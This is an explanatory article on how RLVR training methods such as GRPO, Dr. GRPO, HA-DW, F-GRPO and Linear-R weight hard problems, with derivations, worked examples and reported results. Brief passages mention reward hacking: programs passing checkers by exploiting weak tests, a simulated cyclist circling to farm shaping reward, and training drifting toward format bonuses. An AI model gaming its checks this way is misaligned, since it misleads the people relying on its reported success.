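# Reward shaping that focuses reinforcement learning on problems a model gets wrong

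## How reinforcement learning from checked answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The method depends on the model sometimes getting a problem right, because the standard procedure has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Researchers have proposed many ways to direct more of the training toward problems where this happens, including heavier weights, selective sampling, hints, and rewards for longer reasoning after a failure. They often call these methods "reward shaping", an older term with a narrower meaning.

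*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Chat assistants are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores each response after learning to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a simple function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It applied this reward to roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of grade-school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions whose constraints a program can test. Adding the learned model's scores to the reward made the results noisier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other domains where the method applies, including code with unit tests, formal proofs and games with a winner. It describes the method's main advantage as the absence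 of a learned judge whose errors the model being trained could exploit. It also warns that an answer can still pass the check without being right, as when a program exploits weak tests.

### One training step

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gives the example of a number puzzle in which the model must build an expression that equals 952 from 3, 6, 25, 50, 75 and 100, using each number at most once. The model first samples a group of attempts, say eight. Each attempt, called a "rollout", is one complete response, including both reasoning and answer. The attempts differ because the model draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from its own probabilities. One might end in ((100 + 6) × 3 × 75 − 50) ÷ 25, which is 952, and another in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50, which is 950. A program called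 the checker, or verifier, evaluates the final expression and returns 1 for the first attempt and 0 for the second, the same score it would give gibberish. A correct expression gets 1 even if the reasoning before it is muddled, because the verifier checks only the final expression.

The update then moves the model's parameters θ along the policy gradient, which fits on one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

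Here J is the expected reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt y in response to problem x. Moving the parameters along the gradient of log π(y | x) makes y more probable. The advantage, A(y), scales this move; if the advantage is negative, the update makes y less probable.

One could use the raw 0 or 1 as the advantage, and the classic algorithm REINFORCE does. Wrong attempts then have no effect of their own, and a routine success on an easy problem gets as strong a push as a rare success on a hard one. It makes more sense to compare each reward with what the model could expect to earn on that problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind Tülu 3, trains a second network to predict this expectation, typically one about as large as the model itself. The developers of *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with the second network and used the rest of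 the group as the yardstick. They called the result Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{standard\ deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage, so training on a successful attempt reinforces its false starts along with the step that led to the correct answer. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model, but the formula works just as well with a checker's rewards of 0 or 1.

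Suppose one of the eight attempts at the puzzle is correct. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ +2.65, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in any group.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
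|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

If none of the eight attempts is correct, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for each attempt. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, and every advantage is 0. The same happens when all eight attempts are correct. A problem's effective weight is its contribution to the update as a function of how often the model solves it. In GRPO, this weight is greatest for problems the model solves half the time. A problem solved only once in eight attempts has less weight, even though its one correct attempt gets a large advantage of +2.65.

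GRPO uses two methods to keep a single step from changing the model too much. It clips the update, so an attempt stops adding to the objective once its probability has moved by more than a set ratio. It also subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference copy of the model, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The Tülu developers found that with a weaker penalty the model drifted further from its starting point, and that more drift usually meant a lower average score across all their tests, even though the model did better on the tasks it was training on.

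DeepSeek-AI, the company that developed GRPO, applied it on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step took 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, 512 attempts in all, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and to putting the reasoning between the required tags, and it did not depend on the reasoning's content or length. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and its responses grew steadily longer during training. For most of the run an attempt could reach 32,768 tokens, so 16 failed attempts at one question could use half a million tokens without producing a correct answer to reinforce.

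### Which problems count as hard

A problem's pass rate, p, is the probability that the current model answers it correctly on a single attempt. It can't be observed directly, so the training program estimates it from the group of attempts. One correct attempt in eight, for example, gives an estimate of 0.125. A hard problem is one with a low pass rate for the model being trained, regardless of how hard people find it.

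A problem's difficulty for a model can differ greatly from its difficulty for a person. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short Python exercises that Codex, an early OpenAI code model with 12 billion parameters, solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The last exercise asks for a function that undoes a simple shuffling of letters, and it provides the code that does the shuffling. A competent programmer would not rate it two hundred times harder than the first. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the full set of 164 exercises, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each, and a version with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%.

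Pass rates change during training. Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on number puzzles like the one above, with sixteen attempts per problem. At the start, the model solved about 2.5% of the test problems, and nearly all the training problems had pass rates close to zero. After about 200 steps, it solved about three quarters of the test problems, but many training problems still had very low pass rates. By then, a list of hard problems made before training would have been mostly out of date, so a scheme that targets hard problems has to keep re-estimating which ones are hard.

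The estimates are rough, because groups are small. A mixed group contains both correct and incorrect attempts, and an all-failed group contains only incorrect ones. For a problem with pass rate p and a group of N attempts, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, write the probability of a mixed group as

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct is 99% at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.125 and only 8% at p = 0.01. A group in which every attempt failed is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot solve the problem at all. At a pass rate of one in ten, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt. If every puzzle had a pass rate of 2.5% for the Qwen model at the start of its training, two thirds of the groups of sixteen would contain no correct attempt, and the share would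 be higher if the pass rates varied around that average.

### Pass@k and entropy

Most benchmark scores for reasoning models are pass@1 scores, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The shuffling exercise that Codex solved once in two hundred attempts has a pass@100 of about 0.39, and the exercise with a pass rate of 0.17 has a pass@10 of about 0.84. Across all the exercises, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

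In practice the pass rate is only an estimate, and putting the estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random choice of k among the n would miss all of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of eight attempts is correct and k = 4, this formula gives 0.5, because a random four of the eight attempts include the correct one half the time. The naive formula, 1 − (1 − 1/8)^4, gives 0.41.

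Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Plyusov and colleagues found that GRPO with groups of eight beat GRPO with groups of two on pass@1 but did worse on pass@256, both on the 2025 AIME and on a test of instruction following. In their explanation, GRPO can reinforce only the correct solutions that appear in a group, so rarer correct solutions that the group missed can lose probability even while the total probability of being correct rises. The model then solves its usual problems more reliably but has fewer ways to solve unusual ones. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does more than concentrate probability on solutions the model already tends to find. Plyusov and colleagues cite studies in which trained models did worse than their own base models when both got enough attempts, and others in which longer training extended what a model could solve.

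Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices of next token are, and so indicates how much its attempts vary. For a set of options with probabilities qᵢ, it equals −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. Two tokens at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, while two tokens at 99% and 1% have 0.08 bits. Variety helps when the model gets many attempts. Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities and raises entropy as it increases, and found that one of their smaller models did best at 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100. Training can drive entropy toward zero. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The attempts in a group then become near copies of one another, so the group tends to be all correct or all wrong,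 which makes the advantages zero.

### Reward shaping, strictly and loosely

In older reinforcement learning, shaping meant adding small rewards for an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. This went wrong often enough that researchers needed a theory of it. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use the example of a bicycle on a short track to explain the problem. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal but forgets to penalize moves away from it. A move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more points than one that reaches the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist rode around its starting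 point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The cure comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, with γ = 1 and potentials that rise by 3 per position, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3. Any round trip adds up to nothing, because the intermediate potentials cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other added reward (apart from rescaling the original one) can change it unless one assumes more about the task.

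Some work extends this strict sense of shaping to language models. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a potential that rewards tokens that seem to bring the response closer to its end, without rewarding short responses as such. The proof of the guarantee assumes a fixed potential, so it doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the model. The basic form of GRPO is another obstacle because it gives a whole attempt one reward and one advantage. All attempts at a problem start from the same state, the bare problem, so with γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards in every attempt add up to the same constant. Subtracting the group mean removes that constant, so strict shaping can make a difference only if different tokens get different advantages.

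That may be part of why RLVR papers use the term so loosely. In the loose sense, reward shaping is any change to the reward, and often any change to the advantage, meant to steer training, whether or not the best policy stays the same. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for reasoning in a single language when training R1, the successor of R1-Zero, and accepted slightly worse performance in exchange for more readable text. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favor longer runs or delayed endings, and that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which course of action is best.

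A loose reward is most likely to mislead training on hard problems. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) considers a reward that gives the most for a correct answer, less for a wrong answer in the right format, and the least for everything else. When correct answers are rare and the format is easy, its analysis predicts that training will drift toward getting the format right instead of the answer. GRPO's normalization makes this worse. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail, but four receive a format bonus of 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for those four and −1 for the rest, the same as if the four had been correct.

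### Where a scheme can intervene

DeepSeekMath breaks a training method into the source of its data, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns both into a coefficient on each attempt's gradient. Schemes that focus training on hard problems can change any of these parts, and schemes with the same aim can have quite different effects depending on which part they change.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation after any change to the reward is applied, so the scale of the reward drops out. If a developer triples the reward for solving a hard problem and leaves the reward for wrong answers at zero, training does not change. A reward has an effect only if it differs between attempts in the same group, as a format bonus or a length reward (a part of the reward that depends on the number of tokens) can.

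A change to the advantage is applied after normalization, so a factor of three does triple the push. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) treats such a change as altering the quantity that training maximizes. Heckel and colleagues explain that, with 0/1 rewards, using a weight that depends on the pass rate amounts to maximizing some function of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. A model that could solve every problem would maximize any increasing function of the pass rate, so the choice of function would not change the ideal end point. The choice matters because real models stop well short of that point and have to improve on some problems before others, or at the expense of others.

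The choice of which problems a model attempts can increase or reduce its training on hard ones. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, filters out problems on which no attempt succeeds. This saves effort but temporarily leaves the hardest problems out of training.

Finally, giving the model help with a problem raises its pass rate, while the other interventions only change how training responds to that rate. With a hint or the opening steps of a known solution, some attempts may succeed in a group where all would otherwise fail. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* takes a related approach and trains on the steps of expert solutions. However, a model that solves a problem with help may still fail the same problem without it.

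Concentrating on failures is much older than language models. Boosting, which dates from the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and gives each new one more weight on the examples its predecessors got wrong. Hard-example mining, common in computer vision, searches a large pool for images that a detector misjudges and trains on those. Prioritized replay stores a reinforcement-learning agent's past experience and most often revisits the moments where the agent's predictions were furthest off. Plyusov and colleagues borrow from focal loss, a related method that shrinks the contribution of examples a model already handles well. In all of these methods, an example with a wrong label looks just like a hard one. But in boosting and hard-example mining, each hard example comes with a label, so extra weight pulls the learner toward an answer. In RLVR, the signal on a hard problem comes from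 the model's own attempts, and if all of them failed, extra weight can only push the model away from those failures.

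## How much a hard problem counts in the standard update

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, and both steps affect how much a hard problem counts. Some researchers say GRPO gives very hard problems too much weight, while others say it neglects them.

### From advantages to weights

Suppose a share q of the attempts in a group is correct, and rewards are 0 or 1. Subtracting the mean leaves each correct attempt with an advantage of 1 − q and each wrong one with −q. Let u₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the correct attempts, the direction in which the parameters must move to make those attempts more probable, and let u₋ be the same average over the wrong attempts. Averaged over the group, the update is

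$$q(1-q)\,u_+ - (1-q)\,q\,u_- = q(1-q)\,(u_+ - u_-)$$

The difference u₊ − u₋ points toward the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones, and the factor q(1 − q) determines how far the model moves in that direction. This factor is also the variance of the rewards. Dividing each advantage by the standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), therefore leaves

$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,(u_+ - u_-)$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this holds exactly for a mixed group of any size and a model with any number of parameters. Their result covers the first update after sampling and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. In a large group, q is close to the pass rate p, so a problem's effective weight is p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it.

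| Pass rate p | Weight without the division, p(1 − p) | Weight with the division, √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 | 0.109 | 0.33 |

Under both rules, a problem the model solves half the time counts most, and a problem it solves once in eight attempts counts the same as one it fails once in eight. The division narrows the gap between hard and medium problems. Without the division, a problem with a pass rate of 1/8 has 44% of the weight of one with a pass rate of 1/2, and with the division it has 66%. At a pass rate of 1%, the figures are 4% and 20%.

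The weight multiplies u₊ − u₋, whose length also varies from problem to problem. If a model's correct and incorrect attempts at a problem push the parameters in nearly the same direction, the update will be small even when half the attempts succeed.

### What training maximizes

The same weights follow from asking what quantity each rule increases. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training methods with 0/1 rewards all push up an average over problems,

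$$J = \mathrm{average\ over\ problems\ of\ } h(p)$$

where h is an increasing function that depends on how the method computes its advantages. If an update raises a problem's pass rate slightly, h rises by that amount times the slope h′(p). The slope is therefore the value that training places on each further bit of pass rate.

Without the division, h(p) = p and the slope is 1 everywhere. Training then maximizes the average pass rate, and one more percentage point is worth the same on any problem. With the division, the function is

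$$h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad h'(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The objective's slope is 2 at a pass rate of 1/2, about 3 at 1/8 and about 10 at 1%. Raising a pass rate from 0 to 1/8 adds 0.72 to the objective, as does raising it from 7/8 to 1, while an equally large rise from 7/16 to 9/16 adds only 0.25. Statisticians have long used this function on observed proportions because it makes the sampling noise about the same size whatever the true proportion is.

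A hard problem's pass rate changes little when the parameters change, so a steep slope alone does not produce a large update. The gradient of the pass rate is p(1 − p)(u₊ − u₋), which shrinks toward zero as p does. Multiplying this gradient by the slope gives √(p(1 − p))(u₊ − u₋), the weight derived above.

The arcsine objective assumes very large groups and no added constant in the denominator. Davis and Recht also derive the exact function for finite groups, and find that a larger constant brings the objective closer to the plain average pass rate. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation when computing the advantage gives an objective close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and averaging the update over only the correct attempts gives one close to log p.

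Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. They compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, each of which does better on some tasks. They also acknowledge that the practical effect of the choice is hard to predict when training covers many problems, as it always does.

Heckel and colleagues estimate the effect on speed using an idealized model that can adjust the probability of each response separately, with a penalty on how far it moves in one step. In this model, a problem's log-odds of success rise at each step in proportion to the slope h′(p). Without the division, all problems gain log-odds at the same rate, and a problem that starts at a 1% pass rate takes 2.4 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 12.5%. With the division, it takes 1.6 times as long.

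### Does the division favor hard problems?

The claim that GRPO overweights hard problems comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When nearly all attempts at a problem succeed or nearly all fail, their rewards have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages. Liu and colleagues call this a "question-level difficulty bias". Many reinforcement-learning programs also normalize advantages, but usually across the whole batch, which scales all problems alike. Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops a division by response length, which they blame for wrong answers growing ever longer.

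In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint, that methods like GRPO can learn too little from hard problems and exploit easy ones too much.

The two sides are using different baselines. GRPO favors hard problems compared with the undivided rule, raising the weight at a pass rate of 1/8 from 44% to 66% of the weight at one half. But it still gives hard problems less weight than medium ones. Whether that is too much or too little depends on the goal of training. The undivided rule exactly matches the goal of maximizing the average pass rate, and the division distorts it. If the goal is instead to make the model solve problems it now mostly fails, even the divided rule gives most of its weight to other problems.

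When a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, the success gets an advantage of +2.65, but the average size of the eight advantages is 0.66, against 1 when four attempts succeed. Verma's book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), states that very easy and very hard prompts get systematically larger advantages than those the model solves half the time. This is true only of the rare success or failure in a group, not of the group as a whole.

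The total effect also depends on how many problems of each kind the training set contains. Bay and Yearick applied both formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates measured from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Without the division, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total weight. With it, their share rises to 24.7%, while the share of problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. The extreme problems have more total weight than the medium ones only because there are so many of them. Extra weight on extreme problems the model already solves doesn't help with its failures, and this could be about half of the increase or more.

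These shares assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that the division raised the share of the extreme problems only from 14.3% to 17.0%. They simulated 6,000 problems, each with a single adjustable number that determines its pass rate, and drew the starting difficulties from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of the problems that started out hardest had an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

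That result fits the formulas, but it is weak evidence about language models. In the simulation, learning one problem does not affect the others, but a real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so learning one can affect the rest. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is also at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. At equal learning rates, some of the lead would come from larger steps on all problems.

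Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. They reported that Dr. GRPO kept the model's accuracy while making its wrong answers much shorter. Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length as well as the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the standard deviation.

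### Why small groups give rare successes too little credit

The formulas so far treat the group's success rate as the true pass rate. With eight attempts, it can be far off, and on hard problems it is consistently too high in the groups that produce an update.

If a model with a pass rate of 0.1 on a problem attempts it only twice, the attempts produce a learning signal only when one succeeds and the other fails. The mean reward is then 0.5, so the correct attempt's advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Measured against the true pass rate, it would be 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

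Larger groups reduce the error without removing it. A mixed group contains at least one success, so with eight attempts its mean can't be lower than 0.125, even if the true pass rate is 0.01. Yang and colleagues give the average of the group mean q over mixed groups of G attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid \mathrm{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the average mean of a mixed group is 0.176. The error disappears when all groups are included, even those that training ignores, because 57% of groups are mixed and nearly all the rest have a mean of zero, which brings the overall average to 0.1. Yang and colleagues claim a bias only within mixed groups. In these groups, the mean is on average too high for problems with a pass rate below one half and too low for problems with a pass rate above it. As a result, correct attempts at hard problems get too little credit,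 and wrong attempts at easy problems get too small a penalty.

How much this matters depends on the division. Yang and colleagues derive formulas for the average advantage of a correct attempt in a mixed group, with and without it. For groups of eight, they give these values:

| Pass rate | Without the division: credit from the true pass rate | Without the division: average credit given | With the division: credit from the true pass rate | With the division: average credit given |
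|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 3.00 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 9.95 | 2.58 |

Without the division, the shortfall is about one eighth at all three pass rates. It arises because the mean that training subtracts from each attempt's reward includes that reward, so a success raises the mean it is compared with. Bay and Yearick show that comparing each attempt with the average of the other seven multiplies every advantage by 8/7. A slightly higher learning rate would do the same, so this part of the error hardly affects the balance between hard and medium problems.

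With the division, the shortfall grows with difficulty, from 6% at a pass rate of one half to 74% at 1%. A lone success in a group of eight gets a credit of √7 ≈ 2.65, whether the true pass rate is one in eight or one in a thousand. When the pass rate is far below one in eight, nearly every mixed group contains just one success, so the credit per success stops rising as problems get harder. The problem's total weight then falls in proportion to its pass rate, as it does without the division.

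At ordinary group sizes, the division therefore provides little of the extra emphasis it seems to place on very hard problems. The large-group formula gives a problem with a 1% pass rate 20% of the weight of one the model solves half the time. With groups of eight, the harder problem gets under 6%, not much above the 4% it would get without the division. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group weight takes 11 attempts for a problem with a 50% pass rate and 69 for one with a 5% pass rate.

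### A correction based on the model's recent success rate

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate, C, of the share of all attempts that succeed, and moves it toward the success rate of each new batch, faster when the estimate has recently been unstable. A problem counts as hard if its group's success rate q is below C. HA-DW then multiplies each advantage by

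$$\Phi = \lambda\, e^{\pm |q - C|}$$

The sign is positive for correct attempts at hard problems, which get too little credit, and for wrong attempts at easy ones, which get too small a penalty. It is negative for all other attempts. The constant λ scales all advantages equally, and values of 1.3 and 1.5 worked best.

Suppose C is 0.5, λ is 1.3, and one attempt in eight succeeds. The gap is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the correct attempt's advantage is multiplied by 1.3 × e^0.375 ≈ 1.89 and rises from 2.65 to 5.0. The wrong attempts' advantages are multiplied by 1.3 × e^−0.375 ≈ 0.89 and go from −0.38 to −0.34. The correction therefore mainly changes the advantage of the correct attempt. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages stay at zero.

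Yang and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. They added HA-DW to GRPO and to two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. The average score rose in all nine combinations of model and algorithm, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, it rose from 46.5 to 48.7. On MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, that model gained 3.4 points on the two hardest levels and changed little on the others. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes fell. With GSPO, for example, the same model went from 20.0 to 19.6 on the 2025 AIME.

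The gains may not come from removing the bias. Doubling the group to sixteen attempts also reduces the bias, but it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by only about half a point, while HA-DW with eight attempts raised it by about two. HA-DW also makes the update larger through λ and shifts weight toward rare successes, and either change might help for reasons unrelated to estimation error. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed C of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave an average between 47.8 and 48.1, so the running estimate accounts for less than half of the gain.

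Correcting the bias from the group itself is also difficult, because the theorem starts from a problem's true pass rate, which a training program has to estimate from a result such as one success in eight attempts. Yang and colleagues checked this on two training sets. From each, they took 50 problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had solved exactly once in eight attempts, then sampled 128 attempts at each problem. The success rate was below one in eight for 24 of the 50 problems from MATH and only 15 of the 50 from DAPO-Math-17k. For the rest, the group of eight had not overstated the pass rate, and the single success had received at least as much credit as the larger sample would justify. HA-DW multiplies the advantage by the same factor in both cases, because the group's result is one success in eight either way.

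## Giving more weight to problems the model usually fails

HA-DW raises the credit for rare successes to correct an estimation error. Other researchers want hard problems to count for more even without such an error. They multiply every advantage in a group by a factor that depends on q, the share of correct attempts, and the problem's effective weight changes by the same factor. F-GRPO and Linear-R are two schemes of this kind. In large groups, where q is close to the pass rate p, they produce these weights:

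| Pass rate p | GRPO, √(p(1 − p)) | F-GRPO with γ = 1, (1 − p)√(p(1 − p)) | Linear-R, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7/8 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.125 |

Multiplying a whole column by a constant would have much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so only the ratios within a column matter. GRPO weights problems with pass rates of 1/8 and 7/8 equally, but under both F-GRPO and Linear-R the harder one counts seven times as much. These two schemes differ in how they weight hard problems relative to medium ones. A problem with a pass rate of 1/8 gets 116% of the weight of one with a pass rate of 1/2 under F-GRPO and 175% under Linear-R, compared with 66% under GRPO.

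### F-GRPO and the solutions a group misses

F-GRPO takes its factor from focal loss, introduced in 2017 for training programs that find objects in images. These programs classify a huge number of image regions, nearly all of which show only background. The usual loss for a region is −log p, where p is the probability the program gives to the right label. Focal loss multiplies this by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, a region with p = 0.9 counts only a hundredth as much as before, so the many easy background regions no longer outweigh the few difficult ones.

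Plyusov and colleagues apply the same factor to the advantages of a group:

$$A_i^{\text{F-GRPO}} = (1-q)^{\gamma} A_i^{\text{GRPO}}$$

With γ = 1 and one success in eight attempts, the correct attempt's advantage falls slightly, from 2.65 to 2.32. With seven successes in eight, the wrong attempt's advantage shrinks from −2.65 to −0.33. The factor is never greater than 1, so F-GRPO reduces the weight on easy problems but never increases the weight on hard ones. The pass rate with the greatest effective weight moves from 1/2 to 1/3 for γ = 0.5 and to 1/4 for γ = 1.

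The argument for the factor concerns rare correct solutions, which GRPO can't reinforce if the group misses them. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 2% of its attempts use an uncommon but correct method. If that method has probability τ, the chance that a group of N attempts is mixed but contains no example of the method is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

For this problem, the chance that a group produces an update that leaves out the uncommon method is 48% with two attempts, 84% with eight, 52% with 32 and 8% with 128. Very small groups are often all correct or all wrong, in which case they produce no update. Very large groups usually include the uncommon method. Most developers use medium-sized groups, which often produce an update that leaves it out.

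Plyusov and colleagues then use a simplified model, in which training directly adjusts the probability of each possible answer, to show that correct answers missing from a group lose probability when the group's net reward is positive. They tend to lose more as that reward rises. Groups with many successes therefore lower these probabilities the most, which is the reason for shrinking their updates. In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes, however, it became concentrated on a small fraction of the correct answers. Focal weighting reduced this concentration.

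The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 39,000 mathematics problems. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Attempts per group | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |
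| GRPO, learning rate cut by about a third | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |

With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. It nearly matched GRPO with groups of 32 while using a quarter as many samples. But its pass@256 was no better than the untrained model's, so F-GRPO mostly prevented a loss that GRPO causes.

The last row of the table further weakens the case for focal weighting. Because the factor shrinks most updates, Plyusov and colleagues also ran plain GRPO with a learning rate reduced by about the same amount. This alone raised pass@256 to 69.2, a gain of 5.1 points compared with 6.2 for F-GRPO. The weighting itself may therefore account for only about one point of pass@256 and 0.8 points of pass@1. Selection could also explain part of the pass@1 gain, since F-GRPO's score comes from whichever of three γ values had the highest pass@1 on the same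 benchmarks. Raising γ from 0.5 to 2 lowered pass@1 to 36.1 and barely changed pass@256.

The effect varies more in size than in direction. Plyusov and colleagues tested focal weighting on three models with three algorithms, GRPO and two of its variants. It raised average pass@256 on mathematics in all nine combinations, by 3.9 points on average, and did not lower average pass@1 in any of them.

It's less clear that F-GRPO works by protecting rare solutions. In another experiment, a small model learned to solve mazes, and the checker accepted only one route through each. With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 73.4% to 84.0% and pass@1 from 72.2% to 83.4%. Since there were no other correct routes to lose, the gain must have another source, most likely a better division of training among mazes.

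### Linear-R, MaxRL and the logarithm of the pass rate

Heckel and colleagues increase the weight of hard problems directly. Their simplest scheme, Linear-R, divides by the group's success rate instead of its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - q}{q}$$

If one attempt in eight is correct, the correct attempt gets an advantage of +7 and each wrong one gets −1. If seven are correct, each gets +0.14 and the wrong one still gets −1. Without division, the effective weight was q(1 − q), so dividing by q leaves 1 − q. This weight rises steadily as problems get harder, which explains the name.

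The same weight follows from maximizing the average logarithm of the pass rate. The gradient of the pass rate is p(1 − p)(u₊ − u₋), and the slope of log p is 1/p. Multiplying the two gives

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p = (1-p)\,(u_+ - u_-)$$

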